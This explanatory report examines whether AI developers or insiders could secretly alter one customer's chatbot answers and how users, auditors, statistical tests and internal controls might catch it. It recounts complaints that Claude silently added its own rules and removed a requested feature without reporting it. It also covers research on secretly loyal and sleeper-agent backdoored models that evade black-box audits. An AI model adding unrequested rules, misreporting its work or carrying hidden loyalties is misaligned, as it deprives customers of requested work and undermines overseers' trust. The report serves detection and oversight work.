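After the Fable 5 episode, customers were quicker to suspect interference. In November 2026 Pietro Schirano, whose LinkedIn profile lists past contract engineering work at Anthropic, complained that Claude models "try to sabotage the work at every stage" of machine learning research. Many Reddit users described similar experiences. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) collects the complaints and Anthropic's replies.

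The most specific complaint came from a customer, Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper AI. He was using Claude to build features that filtered people by race and estimated their IQ. He claimed that Claude had "silently added rules" to ignore users' stated preferences about skin tone and had deliberately spoiled the IQ estimates. He also posted what he presented as a record of the work, in which Claude seemed to agree to add the race policy, then removed it without reporting the removal.

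Anthropic denied sabotage. Its spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus attributed some of the reports to "overcaution", in which Claude makes rules for itself during a long task and then sticks to them too rigidly. He advised users to ask Claude to review and remove such rules. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had seen the same problem in Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, and in its own internal work. This evidence, which comes from Anthropic itself, counts against the idea that anybody had singled out Keeper, because a targeted change would not be expected to appear inside Anthropic as well.

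Arbus also told Schirano, "we don't degrade answers about AI research at serving time", meaning while Claude is answering customers. He added that during training Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills, such as writing kernels (the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip). This left Fable 5.2 about as capable in that area as Opus 5.5. So Schirano may have been right that Claude was worse at some of his work than it could have been, even if nobody was interfering with his requests.

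These allegations do not prove tampering. If Kozloski's record is accurate, it shows what Claude did but not why, because an employee's secret instruction, a company policy, a habit from training or a mistake could all produce the same log. Arbus could speak for Anthropic's policy, but a company can sincerely deny tampering that an employee has hidden from it.

### How a change to one customer's answers would come to light

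None of these cases shows an employee of an AI developer secretly changing one named customer's answers. In the two Grok incidents, staff acted without approval, but their changes affected the public at large. Anthropic's hidden mechanisms were more selective, but they were company policy.

| Case | Who made the change | Whom it could affect | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | One employee without approval, according to xAI | Grok users generally | Users read the system prompt |
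| Grok, May 2025 | Somebody who got around the review, according to xAI | Anyone using the Grok bot on X | The bot posted strange replies in public |
| Claude Code decoys, exposed March 2026 | Anthropic | Command-line sessions with the flag on | Anthropic released its source code by accident |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic | About 0.03% of traffic | Critics read the system card |

Such changes may still happen without being discovered, because hardly any of the ways these four cases came to light would expose a secret change to a single customer's answers. Only that customer would see the altered answers, and other people's copies of the prompt would look normal. An employee acting without permission would not describe the change in a system card. Even a leak like Claude Code's might reveal nothing. The leaked code runs on the customer's computer, and it exposed the decoys only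 because it had to request them from the server. A change made entirely on the server would leave no trace in the customer's copy of the software.

The customer may not notice anything wrong either. After Anthropic made the Fable 5 safeguard visible, one LessWrong commenter got a notice that Claude had switched to a weaker model while checking the mathematics in a research paper. The commenter wrote that the work was so good they would not have known without the notice. Another commenter expected Chinese developers to learn within hours to recognise deliberately weakened answers. A third replied that people who had never seen the model's best work on such questions would have nothing to compare the answers with. A customer whose answers had been altered from the first day would have the same problem.

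A simple calculation shows that the lack of known cases is weak evidence that no targeted changes have occurred. Suppose there had been ten, each with an independent 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that all ten stayed secret would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Someone who had thought ten changes and no changes equally likely should then lower their estimate for ten from 50% to about 37%. If each change had a 50% chance of becoming public, the estimate would fall to about 0.1%. Nobody knows the real chance of exposure, and the chances would not be fully independent, since one engineer might reveal several changes at once. But a change to one customer's private answers is surely much less likely to be exposed than one that makes a bot bring up South Africa in unrelated replies.

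The lack of known cases is somewhat better evidence against secret company policies than against secret acts by individuals. A company has to involve the people who design, build and maintain a secret policy, and any of them might object. On LessWrong, one commenter argued that Anthropic could easily have left the Fable 5 safeguard out of its system card. Another suggested that it hadn't dared to, because the dishonesty would have alienated some of its researchers, and a whistleblower would have done far more damage to its reputation than an admission. That is speculation about Anthropic's motives, but the general point is reasonable. A small group has fewer people who might talk, and an engineer acting alone has no accomplice who could report the change.

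## Whether users, auditors or statistical tests would notice

If nobody inside the company reports a secret change, someone outside has to notice it. The customer, who reads the answers, has the first chance. An auditor can also question the model about hidden behaviour, or a tester can compare a large number of answers statistically. Researchers have measured how well these checks work, but almost always for changes that affected everyone who used a service or a copy of a model.

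### What people notice

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers each choose a book from a real Kindle catalogue. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so these were on average no better or worse than the rest. Some participants used an ordinary search page. Others talked to a shopping assistant that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers varied the assistant's instructions.

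Afterwards, participants said whether they thought the system had steered them, and towards which books. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were actually sponsored. Anyone who had noticed no steering scored zero.

| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored titles near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
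| Chatbot that showed sponsored titles first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The chatbot was a third less effective when instructed to hide its persuasion, but people still chose sponsored books nearly twice as often as they did with the search page. Only 14.6% of them reported any steering. The published scores imply that roughly 10% of participants reported steering even when the chatbot described every book neutrally, so such a report would have been weak evidence of persuasion.

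Participants didn't seem to regret their choices much, and people who are content with an answer have little reason to investigate it. When offered a dollar in place of their book, those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as the others. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion.

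The participants had a single, low-stakes shopping session and no second set of recommendations for comparison. A bank whose analysts check a chatbot's work every day would probably be better at noticing a change. But a written instruction to the model was enough to steer the participants, and somebody with access to a customer's system prompt could add one.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative patterns in chatbots' replies, helps explain why people miss so much. Participants often became alarmed when a chatbot brought up their personal lives unprompted, and some grew suspicious when it agreed with everything they said. Many did not recognise manipulation that looked like ordinary chatbot behaviour, such as being agreeable or emotionally supportive. In one scenario the chatbot padded out the conversation but eventually answered correctly, and some participants said "everything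 was fine". This fits the Grok case, in which the public noticed the replies about South Africa because they had nothing to do with the questions.

A chatbot can also change what its users think. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), researchers interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of them writing with an opinionated assistant. The writers had shifted from coming up with ideas themselves to evaluating and developing the assistant's suggestions. Someone who works this way may never think of an argument the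 assistant left out, even if they can reject its bad suggestions.

Some changes are nearly invisible to readers. SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, is a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that lets software identify text as a model's work. It changes only the sampling step, not the model's training. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) reports that the watermark preserves text quality and that software can detect it with high accuracy. This shows that a provider can systematically alter word choice without making answers worse. It is not evidence about persuasion, because a watermark isn't meant to change what an answer claims.

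### Auditors who look for hidden behaviour

Auditors have the advantage of knowing there may be something to find, but how much they find depends heavily on their access. In a 2025 exercise run by Marks and colleagues, some researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and others tried to discover it. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the policy institute FAI, report that the auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data. The team that could only send the model questions failed, and Dillingham and colleagues point out that most outside auditors have only that kind of access.

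Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied something closer to a targeted change. They modified three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 so that each favoured a particular politician when a user showed certain extreme views, and otherwise behaved like a normal assistant. In the researchers' own tests, the models favoured the politician in about 70% of the conversations where they were supposed to, and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations where they weren't.

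The researchers then tried to detect the model's loyalty to a politician with five techniques that rely only on the model's text, collecting 30 answers per technique for each model and varying how much the auditor knew beforehand. When the auditor did not know which politician the model favoured, every technique failed on every model, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation would trigger the behaviour. When the auditor knew the politician, the best detection rate was 17%, from asking the 7-billion-weight version about its loyalty. Many other combinations of technique and model still found nothing.

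An automated auditing tool called Petri did little better. It held 20 conversations with each model at each level of knowledge, and its scores reliably separated the loyal models from unaltered ones only when it was told both the politician and the trigger. Even then, the smallest unaltered model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its conversations, because Petri's questions were so extreme.

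These samples are small. If an auditor finds nothing in 30 independent answers, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 10%. The loyal behaviour also appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own tests, so some of the failed audits may have had little to find. More thorough testing would require many more conversations. An auditor with 100 suspected beneficiaries and 100 possible triggers would need 200,000 conversations to test each combination 20 times. Lamerton and Roger think such a search is impractical unless the auditor can first narrow down the list.

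A customer who suspects tampering has a similar problem. It knows that it would be the target, but it may not know whom the change is meant to benefit or what kind of answer to look for. In the experiment, detection was impossible without knowing who the beneficiary was.

Checking the training data worked better. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each of several training sets for how concerning they were. In a set where one conversation in eight was meant to teach the loyalty, five of the seven top-rated conversations were of this kind. In a set where one in 32 was, the figure was one of three. A random 100 from the first set would contain about 12 such conversations, so more than half of them probably did not get the top rating, but one good lead is enough for a developer to start an investigation. Outsiders rarely see a developer's training data, so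 this method mostly helps a company catch its own staff.

Auditors who have the weights can also examine the model's internal calculations. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained "sleeper agent" models that wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Later work showed that fairly simple classifiers could detect such models from their internal activity, though Lamerton and Roger note that it is unclear whether this would work on a model trained to resist detection. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists using these methods against secret loyalties as an open research problem.

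However good these methods become, an audit of the weights would not reveal a line that somebody had added to one customer's system prompt.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A statistical test can detect a change without anyone having to recognise a suspicious answer. In a two-sample test, the tester collects many answers from two sources and checks whether the two sets differ more than chance would explain. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) develops a version of this test for chatbots.

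The tester first chooses some prompts and collects several answers to each from both a reference model and the service, using the same settings. One answer from each is not enough, because even an unaltered model gives different answers to the same prompt.

Next, the tester measures how similar the answers are. The researchers' preferred measure is simple. It lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they have the same token. The tester averages this over pairs of reference answers, over pairs of service answers, and over mixed pairs with one answer from each source. The distance between the two sources is then:

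distance = (average within reference) + (average within service) − 2 × (average between the two)

Suppose two reference answers match at 30% of positions on average, two service answers match at 34%, and a reference answer and a service answer match at 25%. The distance is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.14. If both sources were the same model with the same settings, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

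Even if the service matches the reference, the distance between their answers will rarely be exactly zero, so the tester also has to find out how large a distance chance alone could produce. One way is to pool all the answers to each prompt, split them at random into two new groups and calculate the distance again, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. Suppose the original distance was 0.14 and only eight of the random splits give a distance at least that large. A difference this large would then arise by chance about 0.8% of the time, and the tester can conclude that the service probably differs from the reference. With a cut-off of 5%, chosen in advance, about one honest service in 20 will fail the test.

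In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test caught a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. The alterations were a watermark (a different one from Google's) and quantization, in which a provider stores the weights less precisely to save money. The test could also detect when a model had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on 1,000 examples of computer code, even when the prompts were about Wikipedia articles. This is encouraging for customers because it suggests that changing a model's weights often affects its answers on unrelated subjects.

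In the summer of 2024, the researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model). Nine companies were using them to serve four of Meta's Llama models. The weights of these models are public, so the researchers could run their own copies as a reference. Eleven of the 31 endpoints differed from Meta's weights. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a completely different model. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

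The test can't identify the cause of these differences. A provider might have quantized the model or made a mistake in its sampling software, and only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect answers. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says the company did not see the results before publication.

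But a later paper, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), found that the same kind of test caught quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5%, which is no better than its false alarm rate. The outputs of two honest copies of the same model could also differ quite a lot, because providers use different software to run it.

### Catching a substituted model

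Providers sometimes have a financial reason to send part of their traffic to a cheaper model. To a tester, this resembles a change that affects only some of a customer's answers. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) at TokenRhythm Technologies developed a test for this substitution and took more account of how honest providers differ.

Their test requires the weights of the model that the provider claims to serve. With these, the tester can calculate how surprising each answer is, which is to say how improbable the model would have found its tokens. The score for an answer is:

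score = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

An answer that scores above 3 is very unusual for that model. But an honest provider may use a different temperature, penalise repetition or add a default system prompt, all of which can shift the scores. Because these choices tend to shift the whole batch together, the tester first finds the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. In a batch of 200, the test allowed between five and eight such answers, depending on the model and settings, before it flagged the provider.

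On 26 honest endpoints, no provider failed more than 6.9% of the time. To measure how well the test caught cheating, the researchers mixed answers from other models into batches of genuine ones. This table gives the chance of catching a substitution with 200 requests at providers' ordinary settings:

| Claimed model | Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
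| Gemma-4-31B | A smaller-running Gemma 4 model | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous Qwen release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous Qwen release, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

With 10% of requests replaced at these settings, the test detected models from other families and cheaper relatives of the claimed model at least 99% of the time. Only the previous release of the same Qwen model was hard to detect. The last two rows are odd because they involve the same substitute model. The test was presumably responding partly to how the outside provider ran the model, as well as to its weights.

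One of the Qwen endpoints added its own system prompt, as its provider openly documented, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. So instructions that a customer can't see may measurably change the answers, even if no single answer looks wrong. This result comes from only one endpoint, though, and running the same test on Claude or GPT-6 would require their weights, which the public doesn't have.

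*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a way to estimate, from the returned text alone, what fraction of requests a service sends to another model. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller with the developer's official API by asking questions at the edge of what a model knows. It caught all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons without a substitution, though with so few comparisons the true false-alarm rate could still be about 17%. A customer could use this kind of test to check a reseller, but the official API is not an independent reference for checking the developer that runs it.

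### Watching one service over time

A customer without an independent reference can compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found a very cheap way to do this. They sent the prompt "x", asked for one token of output, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to its top candidates for that token.

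The probabilities vary a little even if nobody has changed anything. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size and makeup of the batch can slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different chips. The researchers therefore averaged the logarithms of the probabilities over many requests, then randomly regrouped the results to check whether two averages differed by more than chance would explain. They estimated that hourly monitoring would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

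The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three involved open-weight models, and none were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The researchers asked some of the providers what had happened, but Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Some of the 37 could be false alarms, because the researchers had no independent record of real changes, although they had set a very strict threshold.

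Only 23% of the endpoints they reached through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned probabilities at all. In a later paper, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to manage without them. They look for short prompts where the model is almost exactly undecided between two tokens. Before sampling, the model gives each token a score, and the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends on the gap between their scores and the temperature:

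ratio = e^(gap ÷ temperature)

If the model's scores for two possible tokens differ by 0.01 and the temperature is 1, the ratio of their probabilities is about 1.01, so the model chooses each token about half the time. At a temperature of 0.001, the ratio is about 22,000 and the model nearly always chooses the higher-scoring one. At very low temperatures, a tiny change to the model can therefore turn an even split into a fixed answer, which a tester can see after a few requests.

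The researchers used this method to check 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one. Hourly checks would have cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

A customer could run either test from its own account, so both are more useful against a targeted change than anything an outsider could do. A new line in the customer's system prompt should also change how the model answers "x", at least if the line applies to every request. The 2025 paper lists system prompt changes among its targets, but its controlled experiments altered only the weights. Adapters were also hard to detect. After one step of training, an adapter had changed a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning had. An adapter trained enough to plant a particular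 claim would presumably be easier to find, but the researchers did not test that.

The bigger problem is working out what caused a detected change. In the 2025 study, the average endpoint changed nearly once a year, and neither of the providers that replied would explain why. A customer who sees a sudden shift can't tell whether somebody has targeted them or the provider has installed new software. Monitoring also can't detect an alteration made before the customer collected their first answers.

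Frequent testing produces false alarms. Somebody who tests every hour for a year runs 8,760 tests. With a 5% cut-off, about 438 of them would raise an alarm even if the chatbot never changed. A tester can require a much larger difference before raising an alarm, but will then miss more small changes.

### How many prompts it takes

Suppose a service alters its answer to one prompt in 1,000 and the tester can always recognise an altered answer. The chance that *n* independent prompts all get normal answers is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 2,995. The tester therefore has to send about that many prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one altered answer.

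| Share of prompts with an altered answer | Prompts for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Real testers don't recognise every altered answer. If they recognise one in ten, which is roughly how well people did in the book experiment when the chatbot hid its intentions, they need 29,956 prompts to catch a change that affects one answer in 1,000. They may also flag normal answers by mistake. A tester who does this for 1% of normal answers would raise about 30 false alarms in 2,995 prompts, which would be expected to include only three altered answers.

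The calculation also assumes that the test prompts are a fair sample of what the customer asks. If the change affects only questions about one company's shares, no number of prompts about cooking will reveal it. A customer can improve its chances a lot by concentrating its tests on subjects where somebody would have a motive to mislead it.

If the change applies only to another account, a tester will never see an altered answer, however many prompts they send. Researchers and journalists who test a chatbot from their own accounts can find changes that affect everybody, but they can't show that a particular bank or ministry is getting the same answers as they are.

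### Comparing accounts

A customer can get around this limit by sending the same prompts from its own account and a second one, and using the second account's answers as the reference. This doesn't require the model's weights, and a routine update should eventually reach both accounts. The mathematics is the same as for comparing two services. But the studies of served models described above compared providers or dates, and none measured how much answers normally vary between two accounts on the same service.

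That variation could be large, since developers deliberately give accounts different memories, safety settings and models. To make a fair comparison, the customer would have to use the API with memory off and match the accounts' plan, region, settings and model version as closely as possible. Even then, the developer might be testing new software on only one of the accounts.

Comparing more accounts would help. Suppose a customer compares its answers with those from 19 similar accounts and finds which of the 20 differs most from the rest. If the customer's account is not special, it has a one in 20 chance of being the most unusual, so that result would be about as strong as passing the usual 5% threshold. A trial of new software on half the accounts would split them into two groups, with several others in the customer's group. It would be more suspicious if the customer's account differed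 from all the others, though a trial can also start with a single account.

Sending the same prompt from two accounts reveals only changes that depend on the account. If something in the prompt triggers the backdoor, such as the customer's name, both accounts will get the altered answer. The customer can check for this by replacing its name with another company's and seeing whether the answers change in ways that the name alone wouldn't explain.

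Even a clear difference between accounts would not show who had caused it or whether the company had approved it. To find that out, the customer would need the developer's internal records.

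## Access limits, approvals and logs inside the developers

A developer can show who changed a customer's answers, and whether the company approved the change, only if every change to its serving system goes through a process that records it. NIST describes the parts of such a process in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for US federal agencies. AI developers can follow the catalogue voluntarily, but they publish only patchy information about their own practice. Most of it is self-reported, and most of it concerns model theft rather than changes to a customer's answers.

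### Following one change through a well-run company

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer wants to add a line to the system prompt for one customer, a bank. The bank may have asked for shorter answers, or the engineer may secretly want the chatbot to recommend a particular investment fund. Either way, the engineer has to submit the line under their own name to a system that keeps every earlier version, because nobody can edit the live prompt directly.

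Change control works only if the company puts prompts and feature flags through the same process as its program code. CM-3, the change-control rule in SP 800-53, lets each organisation decide which kinds of change to control. A company could therefore follow the rule for code and still let one person edit a prompt alone.

A second person then reads the line and approves or rejects it. NIST's SP 800-53 includes this two-person rule, called dual authorization, only as an optional extra. NIST leaves it out of the standard set of controls even for the most sensitive federal systems. The reviewer should come from outside the engineer's team and ask why a line applies to only one account. A busy reviewer may still approve a line that looks harmless.

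After approval, an automated system packages the change and attaches a digital signature, a code that stops matching if anyone alters the package. The servers will not load a package without a valid signature. This ensures that the servers run the same change the reviewer read, but the signing system does not check whether the change is a good idea.

Google has described a system called Binary Authorization for Borg, which checks that new software or configuration has been reviewed and came from a verified build before it can run. Borg is the software that manages Google's data centres. Google says it built the system largely to reduce the risk from insiders. It first published the description before its Gemini models existed, so the description doesn't show whether Gemini's prompts go through the same checks.

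The next step is a staged, or canary, release, which is useful for ordinary updates but does little against a targeted change. If the line applies only to the bank, the test group will get normal answers, and error-checking software may not flag the bank's answers.

The process also logs the author, the reviewer, the time and the exact change. AU-9, the rule on protecting logs in SP 800-53, requires an organisation to prevent unauthorised people from altering or deleting them. Its optional additions include keeping logs on a separate machine, giving most administrators read-only access, and requiring two people to approve a deletion.

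Finally, somebody who had no part in the change reads the log. An efficient way to find a secret change for one customer is to list every setting that applies only to that customer's account and match each to a request from the customer. The investment-fund line would stand out because the bank never asked for it. An auditor who only checked that every change had two approvals would miss it.

| Step | Lone engineer | Two people who collude | Emergency access | Executive's order |
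|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named author | Cannot act anonymously | Author's name is on record | Name is on record | Record may omit the executive |
| Independent reviewer | Can stop the change | Approves it | Reads it only afterwards | May feel unable to refuse |
| Signed build | Prevents a swap after approval | Lets the change through | May be bypassed | Lets the change through |
| Staged release | Unlikely to reveal it | Unlikely to reveal it | Usually skipped | Unlikely to reveal it |
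| Protected log | Keeps evidence | Keeps evidence | Keeps evidence | Keeps evidence, perhaps with a false reason |
| Later review | Can expose it | Can expose it | Can expose it | Works if the reviewer is independent of the executive |

Two people who collude can defeat the approval step, but the company can make this harder by assigning reviewers at random. An engineer who can choose the reviewer needs only one willing colleague. If the company picks the reviewer at random from 20 qualified people, and only one of them is willing to help, the chance of getting that person is 5%. NIST similarly recommends rotating the people who share dual authorization to reduce the risk of collusion.

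When a chatbot is failing for millions of people, an engineer may have to fix it before a reviewer is available. Google's system allows this through an emergency bypass that leaves a record. The bypass should also expire automatically, and someone should review every use of it the next day. Otherwise, it becomes an easier way to change production than the normal approval process.

An executive's order is different because the people who carry it out may believe it is legitimate. If the chief executive privately asks two engineers to make the chatbot favour a fund, it can give the altered answers even if every control works as intended. The log helps only if its readers report to someone the executive can't overrule, such as a board committee, or if one of the engineers objects and has a safe way to complain. If the company decides to make the change through its normal process, the log will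 show only an authorised change.

### What Anthropic has published

In *Frontier model security* (2023), Anthropic endorsed a strict version of two-person access, in which nobody has permanent access to critical production systems and anyone who needs to use them must ask a coworker for time-limited access. Anthropic wanted developers to apply this to all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy their most advanced models. That would include the system that assembles the bank's prompt.

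Anthropic's more detailed plans were narrower. In October 2024, according to the policy history on its website (Anthropic, 2026), the company planned to require approval from more than one person and mandatory review of production code, with the stated aim of removing permanent, high-level access to model weights. Staff who wanted access would have to use a hardware security key, give a reason and get another employee's approval. The security team would review infrastructure changes, and software packages would need a record of where they came from. Anthropic also planned to install decoys, including fake weights, to catch intruders. It called these descriptions non-binding but said many of the measures were already in place.

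Anthropic then limited its promises about insiders. In May 2025 it adopted a set of protections called ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. The security half was meant to stop people from illicitly obtaining the model's weights, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The same month, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats the security standard had to withstand, where previously it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. An engineer with years of experience on the serving system might well count as sophisticated, so the standard gave customers little reason to expect protection from that person.

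Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends a much more ambitious standard for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations unilaterally. Once AI can do the work of large research teams, the policy calls for controls on employees "up to and including the company's CEO" and its most privileged technical staff. It also recommends that developers account for the possibility that somebody will modify a model without permission.

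The policy also covers only catastrophic risks, which Anthropic defines as the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. A change that sends one bank's clients to a bad investment fund would not qualify. Some of the same controls would still protect the bank, because a log of production changes is useful whatever the motive for a change, but the bank can't cite the policy as a promise about its chatbot's answers.

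In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on October 19, 2026, Anthropic (2026) aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities by January 1, 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. It also aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. The company says it may change these goals, and it's unclear whether "development activities" would include an edit to one customer's prompt.

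Anthropic's monitoring still had gaps in the summer of 2026. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that offline monitoring, which examines records after the event instead of blocking actions as they happen, did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* said that the company had expanded this monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier models as agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The company was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, though it is harder to stop an employee who does so deliberately.

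Outsiders have checked only a little of this. *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage the company's work, using non-public evidence from Anthropic. The review covered the model's behaviour with the company's safeguards in place and did not test whether two employees could change a customer's prompt. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the power to request an external review of the August risk assessment but had not used it, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

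Anthropic staff can also report breaches of the company's scaling policy. Anthropic promises an anonymous channel, more than one possible recipient, protection from retaliation and quarterly reports to the board. A complaint about the officer who runs the policy can go to a board member. The engineers in the executive example could use this channel, but a biased answer about investment funds might not count as a breach of the policy. Whistleblower law may help them more.

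### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

OpenAI has described a control much like the one Anthropic plans. In a 2024 account of how it secures its research systems, the company said that access to storage containing model weights required approval from more than one person and expired after a set time. This is evidence that a leading developer can make two-person approval work in practice. However, the control was aimed at people who might copy the weights, and it covered research systems, not the prompts and flags in ChatGPT.

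Google DeepMind's safety framework of September 2025 set out how much security different models needed, mainly to stop people from stealing the weights. Meta's framework of February 2025 allowed only a small number of experts to access its most dangerous models, with protections against hacking and theft. xAI said in August 2025 that it had enough security to stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. None of these frameworks specified who had to approve a change to one customer's system prompt.

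After the Grok incidents, xAI made more specific promises about prompts than its competitors. xAI and Anthropic both publish the system prompts for their own apps, but the published prompts would not show a line added for one account.

| Developer | Published control closest to this problem | What it covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Approval by more than one person | Weights and production code | Self-reported plan, partly in place |
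| OpenAI | Approval by more than one person, with expiry | Stored weights in research systems | Self-reported |
| Google | Review and verified build before deployment | Company software and configuration | Self-reported |
| Meta | Access for a small group of experts | Its most dangerous models | Self-reported |
| xAI | Mandatory review of edits | Grok's system prompt | Self-reported promise after a failure |

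Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also commission audits under a standard called SOC 2, in which accountants test controls on access and changes. Customers usually have to agree to keep the results confidential before they can read them. These audits may well cover the steps in the bank example, but a customer would need to ask whether the auditor had tested changes to prompts and account settings as well as to code.

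### Protecting a model from theft and from alteration

Developers have reason to worry about theft, because a copy of the weights is worth a great deal of money and a thief could remove the safeguards. A thief has to read the weights and move a very large file off the network, so developers can make theft difficult by limiting how much data can leave. Those limits don't stop a saboteur from adding a sentence to a prompt, and the engineer in the bank example never needs to touch the weights.

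A model with public weights cannot be stolen, because anyone may download it, but an employee at a company that hosts it can still alter the company's copy or the instructions that come with it.

Limiting who can reach the weights reduces the number of people who can copy or replace them, and a log of who opened the storage is useful evidence in either case. But security specialists distinguish between *confidentiality* (keeping information secret) and *integrity* (keeping it free from tampering), and treat them as separate goals.

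RAND, a US research organisation, produced the best-known framework for confidentiality. Its 2024 report on securing model weights defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop:

| RAND level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading states' ordinary operations |
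| SL5 | Leading states' highest-priority operations |

RAND's security levels became a common standard. Anthropic, for example, recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could help well-resourced teams create new biological weapons. RAND included insiders at SL3, but as people who might steal model weights, so a company could reach that level and still let an engineer edit a prompt without anyone else's approval.

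Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argue that integrity has received too little attention. They note that customers notice when a service is down, so companies have a strong commercial reason to keep it available, and that RAND's framework at least partly addresses confidentiality. They found no equivalent framework for integrity, with a list of threats, defined security levels and guidance for developers. They call for tamper-proof logs, programmes to detect malicious insiders, checks on training data, audits of models and monitoring of models in use.

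The published record mostly supports them. ASL-3 and the other developers' frameworks were about theft. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, describes a "Plan C" in which a developer audits its model but doesn't reliably stop anyone from swapping in different weights or a different prompt afterwards. Its author suspects that frontier companies are in this position now, but offers no evidence about any particular company.

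However, the claim of neglect is too broad if applied to software in general. NIST's rules on change control, signed components and logs protect integrity, and companies such as Google applied the same ideas long before chatbots. But AI developers lack a public standard that applies these ideas to prompts, adapters and routing rules.

Anthropic also moved towards protecting the integrity of its models during 2026. In February, it warned in its first risk assessment of this kind that future attackers might manipulate models as well as steal them, and might give them malign goals. By October, it had built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks whether outputs came from a particular set of weights. While developing the prototype, Anthropic began to sign all the tokens that pass between its internal systems, so that the receiving system can detect alterations made in transit. The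 signatures have revealed one fault so far, which Anthropic describes as extremely rare and benign. This suggests that the signatures work, although the company has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge.

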